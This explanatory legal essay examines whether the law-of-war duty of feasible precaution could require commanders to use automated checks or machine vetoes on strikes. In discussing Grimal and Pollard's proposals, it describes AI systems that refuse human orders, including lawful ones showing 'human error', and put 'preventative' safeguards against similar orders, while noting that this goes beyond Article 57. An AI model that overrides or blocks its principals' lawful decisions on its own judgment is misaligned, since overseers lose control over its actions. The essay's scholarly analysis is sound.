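# Whether the duty of feasible precaution in the laws of war could require machine vetoes

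## What Article 57 requires and what a machine veto is

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, is the body of treaty and customary rules that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Under IHL's duty of precaution in attack, a force must take practical steps to make sure that its target is lawful and to spare nearby civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty in detail. Its drafters had human commanders and aircrews in mind. Armed forces can now also use software to examine a strike, and some lawyers argue that the duty of precaution will sometimes require them to.

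Suppose a commander orders a missile strike on a building that intelligence staff have identified as an enemy headquarters. Seconds before impact, image-recognition software in the missile detects a red cross on the roof, the emblem that marks hospitals and medical units. Did the law require the military to put that software in the missile? If so, did it also require the military to let the software call off the strike? A state could accept that it had to install the software but deny that the software had to be able to stop the strike. It might instead have the software send a warning to an officer's screen and leave the missile on course.

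### The clauses of Article 57

Paragraph 1 imposes a general duty on the parties to take "constant care" in military operations to spare the civilian population, individual civilians and civilian objects. It names no rank or role. Because the wording is so broad, lawyers have often treated it as a preamble with no force of its own. Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), rejects that reading on textual grounds in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. Paragraph 2 covers only "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the enemy, whereas paragraph 1 covers "military operations", which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting starts. Quéguiner reasons that a rule with wider scope must be able to create duties by itself. *Principle of precautions*, a guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence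 centre in Tallinn, treats constant care as an obligation of conduct that demands more as the risk to civilians rises.

Paragraph 2(a) is narrower and binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in practice commanders and their staffs. Under 2(a)(i) they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and is neither civilian nor specially protected, as a hospital is. Quéguiner reads this as a duty to use the most effective means reasonably available, to use them systematically, and to look for more information when in doubt, but not as a duty to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. The law requires diligence but does not guarantee a result. The hard cases, where fast software would help most, are targets that appear suddenly and may vanish within minutes. Staffs then run a shortened analysis on criteria fixed in advance. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights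 Watch study of Iraq in 2003, which found that estimates of civilian harm worked rather well for pre-planned targets and badly for sudden ones.

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires the same planners and deciders to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. Means are weapons, and methods are tactics such as the hour or angle of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would probably land in the river rather than on the houses along the banks. A check inside a missile looks like part of the weapon, and therefore part of a means, but software at a headquarters is harder to classify. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) expects unarmed AI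 to become a "method". That classification would affect the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons, means and methods.

Paragraph 2(a)(iii) contains the rule of proportionality. Those who plan or decide on an attack must refrain from launching it if it may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The clause does not contain the word "feasible", so a commander who expects excessive harm cannot justify the attack by pleading that a better option was impracticable.

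Paragraph 2(b) has the same absolute form. It requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or under special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This clause doesn't say who must act either. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists cancellation among the general duties, separately from the additional obligations of those who plan or decide on attacks. Quéguiner goes further and reads the clause as personally binding every member of the armed forces, above all those who carry out the attack and learn something the planners did not know. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only from a given level of command upward. A speaker at the Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) found no basis for that limit in the text and said the duty falls on whoever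 has both the authority and the practical ability to act.

Two episodes from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia show how the clause applies. On 14 April, after several attacks on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military, since Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles, and cancelled the operation. In the other case, a pilot had already released a laser-guided weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby, and he steered the weapon into the woods. So the duty can apply after launch, as long as someone can still redirect the weapon.

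Michael Bothe and colleagues, in a well-known commentary that Quéguiner discusses, object to extending this duty so far down the ranks. They argue that no army can ask each pilot or tank driver to weigh proportionality in the middle of a coordinated operation, because the military advantage comes from the whole operation and may not be visible to an individual. Quéguiner accepts that this is difficult but argues that the duty still applies. A tank driver who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge he is about to shell cannot assume that the planners knew they would be there. He must at least suspend his attack to let them leave or to ask for confirmation of his orders.

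The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves open to whom the error must be apparent, which matters in the case of the missile and the red cross. If the software's detection reaches an officer who can still divert the missile, that officer is in much the same position as the tank driver. If the detection never leaves the missile, no person knows about the emblem, and it would be hard to call the error apparent. Nobody would then be in breach of paragraph 2(b). Any fault would lie with the people who chose a weapon whose software could detect an emblem but not act on it, and the question would again be whether they took feasible precautions in the choice of means.

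Article 57 also requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. These duties are less relevant to machine checks.

### What "feasible" means

Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". Lawyers borrow the definition from a treaty on mines and booby-traps, the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Article 3(10) of that treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations".

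That last phrase was once in dispute. At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, the United States counted "those relevant to the success of military operations" among the relevant circumstances and did not mention humanitarian considerations. Britain and Germany used similar language at that stage. To Quéguiner, the wording seemed to allow belligerents to put their military interests first. Britain corrected it when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, using the formula that includes both humanitarian and military considerations. Germany's declaration on ratification in 1991 also follows that formula, and Canada's 1990 statement and the glossary of Australia's 2006 manual repeat it almost word for word.

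Military manuals then add language of their own on particular duties. Grimal and Pollard compared those of six states:

| State | Verifying the target | Choosing weapons and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Take reasonable precautions | Use a less harmful method if reasonably available, with regard to resources and the mission |
| Australia | Take feasible precautions | Weigh the wider mission; owning precision weapons does not always mean having to use them |
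| Canada | Take all feasible precautions | Take all feasible precautions |
| United Kingdom | Do everything feasible | Cause the least incidental damage compatible with military success, where feasible |
| France | Verify that objectives are not civilian | Take all precautions that are practically possible |
| Germany | Every responsible leader must verify | Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm |

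Grimal and Pollard infer from these differences that French and German forces may have to deploy checking machines as often as possible, while American commanders would be freer to do without them. They also allow that the differences may be partly semantic, and the source of the American wording supports this. "Reasonable" comes from a naval handbook, and the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, connects the handbook's wording to Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The handbook may simply have followed the treaty's wording.

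The American position has since moved as well. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to define feasible precautions in the treaty's terms, which include humanitarian considerations (*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual*, 2024). The manual's examples of precautions include checking a target's location against no-strike lists, reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, and using surveillance platforms to identify targets visually. People already use computers for work like comparing coordinates with a list. Under the manual, commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the available information.

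The manual still calls for "feasible precautions", while Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires "all feasible precautions". Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Richard Durbin had argued in a February 2023 letter that omitting "all" dangerously understates the duty. The word could determine whether a feasible machine check is required, since a force that must take only some feasible precautions could choose others instead. It is unclear how much weight the manual's wording should carry. Caroline Krass, the Defense Department's General Counsel, noted in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the US government as a whole.

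### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined Additional Protocol I, so for them the duty of precaution has to come from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty on the same subject. A customary rule forms when states consistently follow a practice, believing that the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*.

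The usual starting point is the ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL. *Assessing the Authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (Milanovic and Sivakumaran) describes it as almost ten years' work by ICRC lawyers and outside experts, resulting in 161 short rules with supporting practice. Its chapter *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) combines constant care and all feasible precautions in Rule 15. The chapter finds that the rule binds in both international and non-international conflicts, and notes that no state has made a reservation to Article 57(1). Separate rules cover verification and the choice of means and methods. The ICRC has an institutional interest in a broad reading of custom, but the main sceptic, the United States, also accepts the general rule of precautions as custom, according to Lawfare.

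The point mattered in practice in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026. An expert primer from Just Security explains that the Protocol does not apply to that war as a treaty, but that its core rules on targeting generally reflect customary law and apply as custom. On 28 February a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports in March said that a US military investigation had made a preliminary finding that American forces were responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to take all feasible precautions, using the language of the Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) holds that the relevant rules bind all three states anyway, and that if the attack was a mistake, the legal analysis should begin with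 the duty of constant care.

One weakness of customary law here is that it has no agreed text. Treaty parties can argue from the word "all" in Article 57, but a state outside the treaty can dispute whether practice ever made that word part of custom. A lawyer who claims that the United States must use a machine check can still argue that an old duty, which the United States accepts in general terms, covers a new tool. That argument doesn't require a customary rule about machines.

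### Kinds of machine check

An automated check is software that examines a planned or ongoing strike for signs that it would unlawfully harm civilians or protected objects. Existing proposals differ mainly in how much law the software has to apply.

The most ambitious is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it the most advanced prototype of its kind and describe how it works. When the robot's tactical reasoning engine generates a proposed lethal action, a component called the constraint interpreter tests it against constraints that represent the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may open fire. The constraints combine predicate logic, which can express that a certain building is a hospital, with deontic logic, which can express that an act is obligatory, permitted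 or forbidden. The governor is meant to ensure that the robot's final action is permissible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, aim for something similar for all AI agents, including autonomous weapons. Software would evaluate an agent's acts, as it performs them, against the law in force at that moment.

A governor of this kind has to assess proportionality, which means comparing expected deaths with expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Grimal and Pollard quote the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who saw little prospect that opposing belligerents would ever agree on how to weigh deaths against advantage. Galliott and Scholz add that complex machine logic brings a greater risk of fatal errors, especially where interests conflict. Their objection holds even though they are promoting a rival design.

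Their alternative, which they call "minimally-just" AI, leaves almost all legal judgments to people. Humans choose the target and supply the target data from outside the weapon. The weapon carries a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected locations, and signs of surrender, including beacons. If its sensors unexpectedly detect one of these in the area the weapon will affect while it is on the way to the target, the weapon abandons the order, switches to a failsafe behaviour and leaves a log for later review. The software does not assess whether the attack is proportionate or whether a person on the ground is a fighter. It can only suppress an attack that humans have ordered.

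The veto applies only when an emblem appears "unexpectedly". If the planners know about the red cross on the roof and have decided that the building is a lawful target, the emblem is expected and the missile flies on. The design therefore doesn't block a deliberate decision to attack a marked building, even a wrong one. Galliott and Scholz need this limit to deal with enemies who paint red crosses on ammunition stores, which the Protocol prohibits. Once staff have identified a false emblem, they can tell the weapon to expect it.

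Recognition can fail. Galliott and Scholz report an experiment in which markings that imitated wear and tear led a neural network to classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Other researchers then tested a system that first has to locate the sign in the scene, and it read the doctored signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz side with the second result but grant that more research is needed.

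A narrow check also protects only what carries a recognisable sign or appears on a list. Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of schools and hospitals into weapons, but this would not have stopped the Minab strike if the list had come from the same outdated data as the target.

Grimal and Pollard place the check higher in the chain of command. Their "embodied AI" could be an unarmed reconnaissance platform, and they also foresee AI software in command and control that supports decisions on operations. When an order arrives, the system verifies the target, continuously assesses proportionality, and checks for signs that a human flaw such as revenge or self-preservation lies behind the order. Several separate systems do this work, each performing a single computation. Grimal and Pollard want the machine to reject even an order that complies with IHL if the order shows human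 error. This goes beyond Article 57, which aims to spare civilians and does not prohibit a lawful attack for being clumsy or spiteful.

### From alert to final veto

Designers choose what a check looks for and, separately, what happens when it finds something. An advisory alert is at the weak end of the possible responses. The software warns that the roof bears a red cross, but the strike proceeds unless somebody steps in. An officer who is busy, tired or distrustful of the software can let the missile land by doing nothing.

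A machine veto reverses the default, so the strike stops unless somebody acts to restart it. In most versions an authorised person can decide to restart it, which is called an override. The veto's strength depends on details such as how senior that person must be, whether they must give a reason, and how long they have to decide. If any operator can override it with one keystroke, the veto is little more than an alert.

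The strongest form is a final veto, which nobody can lift for that strike. Galliott and Scholz's missile comes close to this, since they describe no way for a human to countermand it in flight, although a planner who specifies beforehand which emblems to expect has issued something like an override in advance. Any check can produce a missed danger, meaning it lets through a strike it should have stopped. Finality adds to the harm from a false block, in which the check wrongly stops a lawful strike. A false block does little harm when an officer can overrule it, but may lead to soldiers' deaths when no one can. Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to aircraft anti-stall systems, which override a pilot to correct an error, but they acknowledge that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of the entire Boeing 737 MAX fleet in 2019.

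Article 57 already contains a human counterpart to the middle of this scale. Quéguiner takes the case of an aircrew ordered to destroy what their superiors believe is a command centre, who find a protective emblem on it. They must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. The attack stays suspended unless further information confirms that the target is military. If software took the aircrew's place, the result would be a veto that a human can override, with a stop as the default. The comparison partly supports making the machine's objection binding, but the aircrew's duty assumes that they can tell a real emblem from a patch of red paint. Whether a program's detection deserves the same deference depends on how often the program is wrong.

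### What forces are known to use in 2026

The best-documented American system works at the other end of the process. It is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson that draws on Reuters reporting, describes this system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. The "stop rule" in Hudson's title is a human procedure that would follow grave civilian harm, with a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting, whereas a machine veto operates before the weapon lands.

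Much less is public about the safeguards around such systems. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still listed questions that legislators should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The Minab strike has meanwhile drawn attention to the targeting software. An internal report attributed the misidentification of the school to human error, not technology. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, the two may be hard to separate because the software shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions. The post argues that a force that uses AI in its targeting must, as part of its duty to verify the target, also take precautions to ensure that the AI is accurate and reliable.

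## The case that commanders must use an available automated check

Lawyers who think that Article 57 can require an automated check apply its existing duty to whatever equipment a force has. In their view, an attacker who could have run a useful check and didn't has broken the rule. Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise incidental harm to civilians.
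2. A precaution is feasible if the attacker can practically take it in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs.
3. An automated check is available for this strike.
4. Running the check would make a mistaken attack or incidental harm less likely than it would otherwise be.
5. Running it would cost little in time, military advantage, danger to the attacker's own forces, or protection for civilians elsewhere.
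6. Therefore an attacker who omits the check breaches Article 57.

Premises 1 and 2 are legal rules, paraphrased from Article 57(2)(a) and the usual definition of "feasible". Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims that may be true of one strike and false of another. Premise 5 is mostly factual, but deciding how much burden counts as "little" is a legal judgment. The conclusion therefore holds only for a particular check in a particular kind of strike. A program that recognises vehicles reliably in open desert may be useless in a crowded city, in which case a commander who left it off there would not breach the duty. The premises also don't require the check to be able to stop the strike, so an advisory alert would satisfy them.

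Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and that weapons may in future carry out that analysis at least as well as people do. Wood (2025) makes a related point about distinction, the principle that attackers must tell military targets from civilians. Wood argues that the principle's core concern is how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves. Jensen and Wood are both defending autonomous weapons against the charge that they are unlawful, and showing that commanders may use a machine does not establish a duty to use one. But if Jensen is right, a commander cannot reject a check merely because it is automated.

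### Authority for using what is available

The nearest thing to official support comes from a review of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set up a committee to advise on whether the bombing justified a criminal investigation. Critics had complained that NATO aircraft flew too high to tell military objects from civilian ones properly, in order to escape Yugoslav air defences. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* says that a commander needs an effective system for gathering intelligence on possible targets, and must make sure that forces use "available technical means" to identify targets properly during operations.

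Software that compares a camera image with known protective emblems easily fits that phrase. In the same paragraph, however, the committee called the obligation to do everything feasible high but not absolute, and it left commanders and aircrews some discretion over which available resources to use and how. Elsewhere it accepted that a commander choosing between weapons may consider stocks, likely future demand, the timing of the attack and the risk to friendly forces. It also warned against judging precautions by a single incident, because a few failures do not necessarily show that precautions are generally inadequate if they have worked adequately in a very high percentage of cases.

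By that standard, a force would find it hard to justify routinely switching off a working check, but a crew might be able to justify skipping it once in a campaign where identification otherwise went well. The committee's report, however, is advice about crimes, not a court judgment. The offence it considered required intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. A state can breach Article 57 without any individual having committed that offence.

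In *Out of the Loop*, the American military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued against a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, partly because existing law already constrains them. They read the duty to verify as requiring full use of any sensors, on the weapon or outside it, that would make identification more reliable. In their view, an attacker must not rely on the autonomous weapon alone if a drone could first narrow down where enemy forces are and sending it is militarily feasible.

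Schmitt and Thurnher also make an argument that does not depend on the word "feasible". Article 51(4)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. If a weapon can distinguish military from civilian aircraft, they think it is clearly unlawful to use it with the relevant sensors off where civilian aircraft might be present. Leaving off a check that is already built into a weapon can therefore make the whole attack indiscriminate. The argument does not cover software that the force never installed, and it is weak where a person has already identified the target carefully by other means.

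Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, an attacker may use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available system would achieve the same objective with less harm to civilians. The same comparison can favour the autonomous weapon. They object that a ban would let attackers lawfully use a human-controlled weapon that does more harm, which implies that without the ban the law would sometimes have required the autonomous one. Thurnher (2013), in *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had made similar points more cautiously a few months earlier. Automated recognition may sometimes verify a target more reliably than a person could. At other times the force may have to add sensors, or use a different type of system that would protect civilians better.

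Schmitt and Thurnher judge feasibility by what a reasonable attacker would do. Sending the drone is not feasible if the danger to it outweighs the improvement in identification, or if it has a more valuable task elsewhere, which may be one that spares more civilians. An attacker can therefore omit a useful check for humanitarian as well as military reasons, so premise 5 has to count civilians outside the target area. These authorities support using sensors and software as sources of information, but they do not say that a machine must be able to stop a strike that a human has ordered.

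### Grimal and Pollard's argument

Grimal and Pollard write that whatever type of AI decision-makers have, they will sometimes have to use it, and that choosing an alternative that causes greater civilian harm would breach the duty of precaution. They present this as following naturally from an earlier point about drones, which can loiter over a target and so make verification much easier. In their view, differences between national manuals affect how often the obligation arises but do not remove it. They also doubt that using such a system would lighten the commander's own duty, so the machine's check would be in addition to the human one.

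In a footnote to this claim, Grimal and Pollard concede that the prospect of less civilian harm does not by itself oblige an attacker to choose one weapon or tactic over another. A commander may need scarce platforms elsewhere or want to save scarce munitions. They later imagine an infantryman with two grenades, one ordinary and one that can assess proportionality before it detonates. The soldier may sensibly keep the second for a densely populated area ahead.

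The concession is consistent with their claim, because it means that premise 4 is not enough without premise 5. It also excuses less for software than for munitions. A soldier can throw the clever grenade only once, whereas a program that compares coordinates with a list of hospitals can run on every strike without being used up. What the program relies on can still be scarce, such as the drone that supplies its images or the officer who reads its results, and a force that pleads shortage would have to show a shortage of one of those. The older debate over whether a force must use precision weapons is therefore only a partial guide.

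Grimal and Pollard go further and postulate that technology that can make additional assessments of distinction or proportionality must also be capable of saying "no". They support this with an analogy to a tactical team on the ground that finds the circumstances manifestly different from those its superiors imagined when they ordered the attack.

The step does not follow logically. A system that assesses a target can be worth having even if it only reports to someone, just as a smoke alarm is worth having even if it cannot turn on the sprinklers. The analogy with the tactical team helps more, but the team's members have legal duties of their own and can judge how far to trust what they see. The analogy shows that somebody must act on the new information, but leaves open whether that has to be the machine.

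Their "robot rules of engagement" describe how the refusal would work. The system first authenticates the order. Besides verifying the target and assessing proportionality, it then tests whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. If the order passes, the system compares it with the wider body of law and the force's own manuals, and looks for improper motives. Grimal and Pollard accept that there might be no need for this last comparison in a fast air battle. At the end the system either lets the order proceed or refuses it in one of three ways:

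- **Passive refusal:** the system tells the order-giver what it has found and allows a similar order.
- **Active refusal:** the system rejects the order at once but allows similar orders.
- **Preventative refusal:** the system rejects the order and puts safeguards in place against similar ones.

To test for practicable precautions, the software would need information on whether another weapon was free, what other operations needed it, and how long the commander could wait. Weighing these factors means judging feasibility, and the ICTY committee left commanders some discretion in that judgment. A check only for hospitals would not need this information.

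Refusal can also mean different things. Passive refusal is close to an advisory alert, or to a machine veto that anyone can override by repeating the order. Preventative refusal is stronger than a final veto on one strike because it extends to future orders. For an order to launch nuclear weapons, Grimal and Pollard settle on passive refusal, although preventative refusal seems at first to be the right answer. They reason that strategic decisions will stay with humans and that the machine should offer "a word of caution, as opposed to an absolute rebuttal". Yet they write in their conclusion that such a machine should abort a nuclear launch if it raises any red flags, which is difficult to reconcile with the earlier passage. If a word of caution is enough for a nuclear launch, it is not obvious why the law should demand a stronger refusal for an ordinary missile.

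Proponents also cite the soldier's duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, which they would extend to machines. This duty is customary law, but it covers only orders that a person of ordinary understanding would recognise as criminal. A 60 percent match between a building's roof and that of a known hospital would not make an order to strike the building manifestly unlawful.

Beyond this minimum, states disagree. Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was unlawful. He failed to persuade the court and left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005, a German court relied on freedom of conscience to acquit a major who had refused to work on a software project that might support the same war. Both cases concerned the legality of the war rather than of a strike, but they show that programmers have little common practice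 to copy. Grimal and Pollard expect these national differences to carry over to machines.

Their observation about human motives is more useful. A soldier who thinks an order is wrong may still obey, out of loyalty to the group or fear of a court martial. A machine does not have these motives. If soldiers often let bad orders pass for such reasons, a machine that could refuse them would prevent harm that one that could only advise would not. However, this is a factual claim that a lawyer cannot derive from Article 57.

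### Whether an alert makes an error "apparent"

Article 57(2)(b), the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, might more directly link checking a target to stopping the strike. If an alert makes it apparent to someone who can still act that the target is civilian or specially protected, that person must stop the strike. But most alerts will be less than certain.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned strikes would hit a protected building by mistake. A check flags 8 of those 10, and also flags 50 of the 990 lawful strikes. Since 8 of its 58 alerts are correct, an alert raises the chance that a strike is a mistake from one in a hundred to about one in seven. An officer who sees the alert has good reason to worry, but could not honestly say that the building's protected status had become apparent. If the check had flagged only one lawful strike, 8 of its 9 alerts would be correct, and "apparent" would be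 a fair description. The legal effect of an alert therefore depends on how accurate the check is and how common mistakes are, and the officer cannot learn either from the alert alone.

The clause is easier to satisfy when the problem is excessive harm, because it need only become apparent that the attack "may be expected to" cause such harm. A forecast can therefore be enough. If software counts forty people walking into a building just before a strike, the count may make that expectation apparent, even though nobody knows how many would die. But someone must still judge the military advantage against which the expected harm is weighed.

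When an alert raises doubt about a target, the attacker still has a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify it, and must take a second look if doing so is easy. During the attack on the Yugoslav convoy on 14 April 1999, for example, planners suspended the attack because of a doubt but cancelled it only after a second look, too late to save many of the people in the convoy. The ICTY committee put the deaths at 70 to 75.

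Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must also consider that person a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, must presume that the enemy is not using it to make an effective contribution to military action. These presumptions are the best legal support for a check that stops the strike by default, because they put the burden on whoever wants to go ahead.

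Not every alert would require an attacker to stop, though. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the doubt must be strong enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and that attacker may consider the value of the target, the danger to friendly forces and the chance of another opportunity. The same alert might therefore require an attacker to hold off on striking a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but not a rocket launcher that is about to fire. Waiting also carries less risk when no crew is in danger. Schmitt and Thurnher note that an unmanned system could hold its fire until someone shoots at it. Grimal and Pollard, citing the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, suggest that unmanned systems should perhaps hesitate for the same reason.

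The presumption about objects also covers only those with a normal civilian use, so an alert about a barracks falls outside it. Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption binds states that have not joined the Protocol. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids the dispute by allowing an attack on a normally civilian object in case of doubt only after "a careful assessment", wording that Schmitt and Thurnher think makes no practical difference. The United States has since moved closer to the treaty. Its Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, but since its July 2023 revision it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

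Together, the duty to verify, the presumptions and Article 57(2)(b) require a force that receives a credible alert to hold the strike, if it still can, until someone resolves the doubt. A force that let its officers dismiss such alerts unread would violate this duty. But good evidence can rebut a presumption, so the duty allows overrides. A person who knows that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store may lawfully continue, so these rules don't support a final veto. Nor do they require a machine to hold the strike, since a force complies equally well if its officers stop for every credible alert.

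### The premise that a machine veto needs

To show that the law requires a machine veto, its supporters must argue the premises again with a veto in place of a check. Premises 1 and 2 stay the same, because an automatic stop can be a precaution like any other. Premise 3 must now say that the force has a check that can stop the strike, or could readily give its check that power. Premise 4 must say that an automatic stop would prevent more harm than a warning to a person would. Premise 5 must also account for the harm done when the machine wrongly blocks a strike.

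The new version of premise 4 is the hard one to establish because it is a claim about officers as well as software. A veto improves on an alert only when people would wrongly dismiss a correct warning. In the example of 1,000 strikes, suppose officers would wrongly dismiss 3 of the 8 correct alerts. A final veto would then prevent 3 more mistaken strikes than the alerts did, but it would also block up to 50 lawful ones. If officers could override the veto, many of those lawful strikes would go ahead, but so would some of the 3 mistaken ones. Which arrangement Article 57 favours depends on these numbers and on what the blocked strikes were meant to achieve.

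People sometimes misread good information, with terrible results. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their system might have detected the airliner's identification signal and prevented the launch. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing on a normal commercial flight path, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Displaying the correct data did not prevent the mistake. This supports the case for a veto, because it suggests that another advisory display might also have failed. But one disaster cannot show how many justified launches the same system would have blocked.

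How strictly the veto is set also matters. Schmitt and Thurnher describe "shut-down criteria" for autonomous weapons, programmed limits at which the weapon either breaks off or asks a human for guidance. They compare these limits with rules of engagement rather than legal thresholds, and expect states to make them stricter than the law. A veto set this way would stop some lawful strikes by design. A state may choose that as a policy, but a strike is not unlawful merely because it exceeds the machine's limit.

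It is easiest to argue that a check should be able to stop a strike, not just warn someone, when nobody has time to react. If a missile detects a red cross two seconds before impact, a warning to an officer comes too late. The only realistic check is software that diverts the missile, so the argument for having a check is also an argument for letting it stop the strike. The short list of protected signs in Galliott and Scholz's design is meant for this situation.

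False blocks could still do harm. Grimal and Pollard think that a fault does less damage in a machine that can refuse force but cannot authorise it. This is plausible for an attack on a headquarters, which the attackers can usually repeat the next day. It is much less plausible for an attack on a launcher about to fire at a town, where a false block could lead to the deaths of civilians whom the attack would have protected.

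## The case that the choice of safeguards stays with commanders and states

Many military lawyers agree that Article 57 can oblige a commander to use a particular piece of equipment in a particular attack, but they reject a standing duty to use it whatever the circumstances. They developed this position in a debate about bombs. In their view, the article sets a standard of care for each attack and lets planners choose how to meet it. One commander might verify a target with a drone and another with a soldier on a hilltop, and both could comply. States decide what to buy and which safeguards to build into their weapons.

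### The debate over precision-guided weapons

A precision-guided munition steers towards its target, usually by following a laser beam or satellite signals. Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the weapons will land. For a B-17 bomber in the Second World War this was about 3,300 feet. By 2005 a kit costing about $20,000 could turn an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one with a circular error probable of about 20 feet. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, traces the rise of such weapons from 8.8 percent of attacks in the 1991 Gulf War to 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

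Some lawyers and campaigners concluded that the law had begun to require these weapons. Stuart Belt argued in the *Naval Law Review* in 2000 that a customary rule was emerging for attacks on urban areas. In February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch said that forces should use only precision-guided munitions in populated areas, and cited the duty to take all feasible steps to minimise harm to civilians. Lucas (2003), in *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*, answered that claim at length. Lucas, a US Air Force major writing a law thesis, found no blanket duty but accepted that the law might require a guided bomb in an individual case. Danielle Infeld had given a firmer no in 1992. (Later writers sometimes list Infeld among the supporters of a duty, but the conclusion that Lucas quotes is the opposite.)

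Scarcity was a central objection. Schmitt describes a commander who has laser-guided bombs and a larger supply of less accurate satellite-guided ones. The commander does not know how long the war will last, and so saves the laser-guided bombs for attacks in which their extra accuracy would significantly reduce harm to civilians. Like Grimal and Pollard's infantryman with the two grenades, the commander may also keep the best weapons for fighting in cities.

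Lucas considers a harder case, in which a force has one satellite-guided bomb left, a load of unguided bombs, and two high-value targets. Target A is heavily defended and has no civilians near it. Target B is lightly defended and surrounded by civilians. Lucas holds that the commander may use the guided bomb on target A, from a safe distance, and drop unguided bombs on target B, even though this will probably harm more civilians than the reverse. The law does not require the commander to endanger a pilot and risk failure at target A to minimize harm at target B.

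Proportionality would still limit the attack on target B. But the answer depends heavily on how much weight the pilot's life and the mission's success deserve. A lawyer who gave civilian lives more weight could apply the same "feasible" standard and conclude that the guided bomb should go to target B.

Guided weapons are not always the better choice. Lucas imagines enemy soldiers assembling in a city park ringed by homes. Unguided bombs that saturate the area suit that target, while guided bombs work best against single points. Lasers do not penetrate cloud, which covered the region for about two-thirds of the 78-day Kosovo campaign and severely hampered British aircraft. A guided bomb that loses its guidance may land farther from the target than an unguided one would have. Schmitt and Widmar (2014) point out in *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* that some precision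 weapons need soldiers on the ground to mark the target, which puts those soldiers at greater risk.

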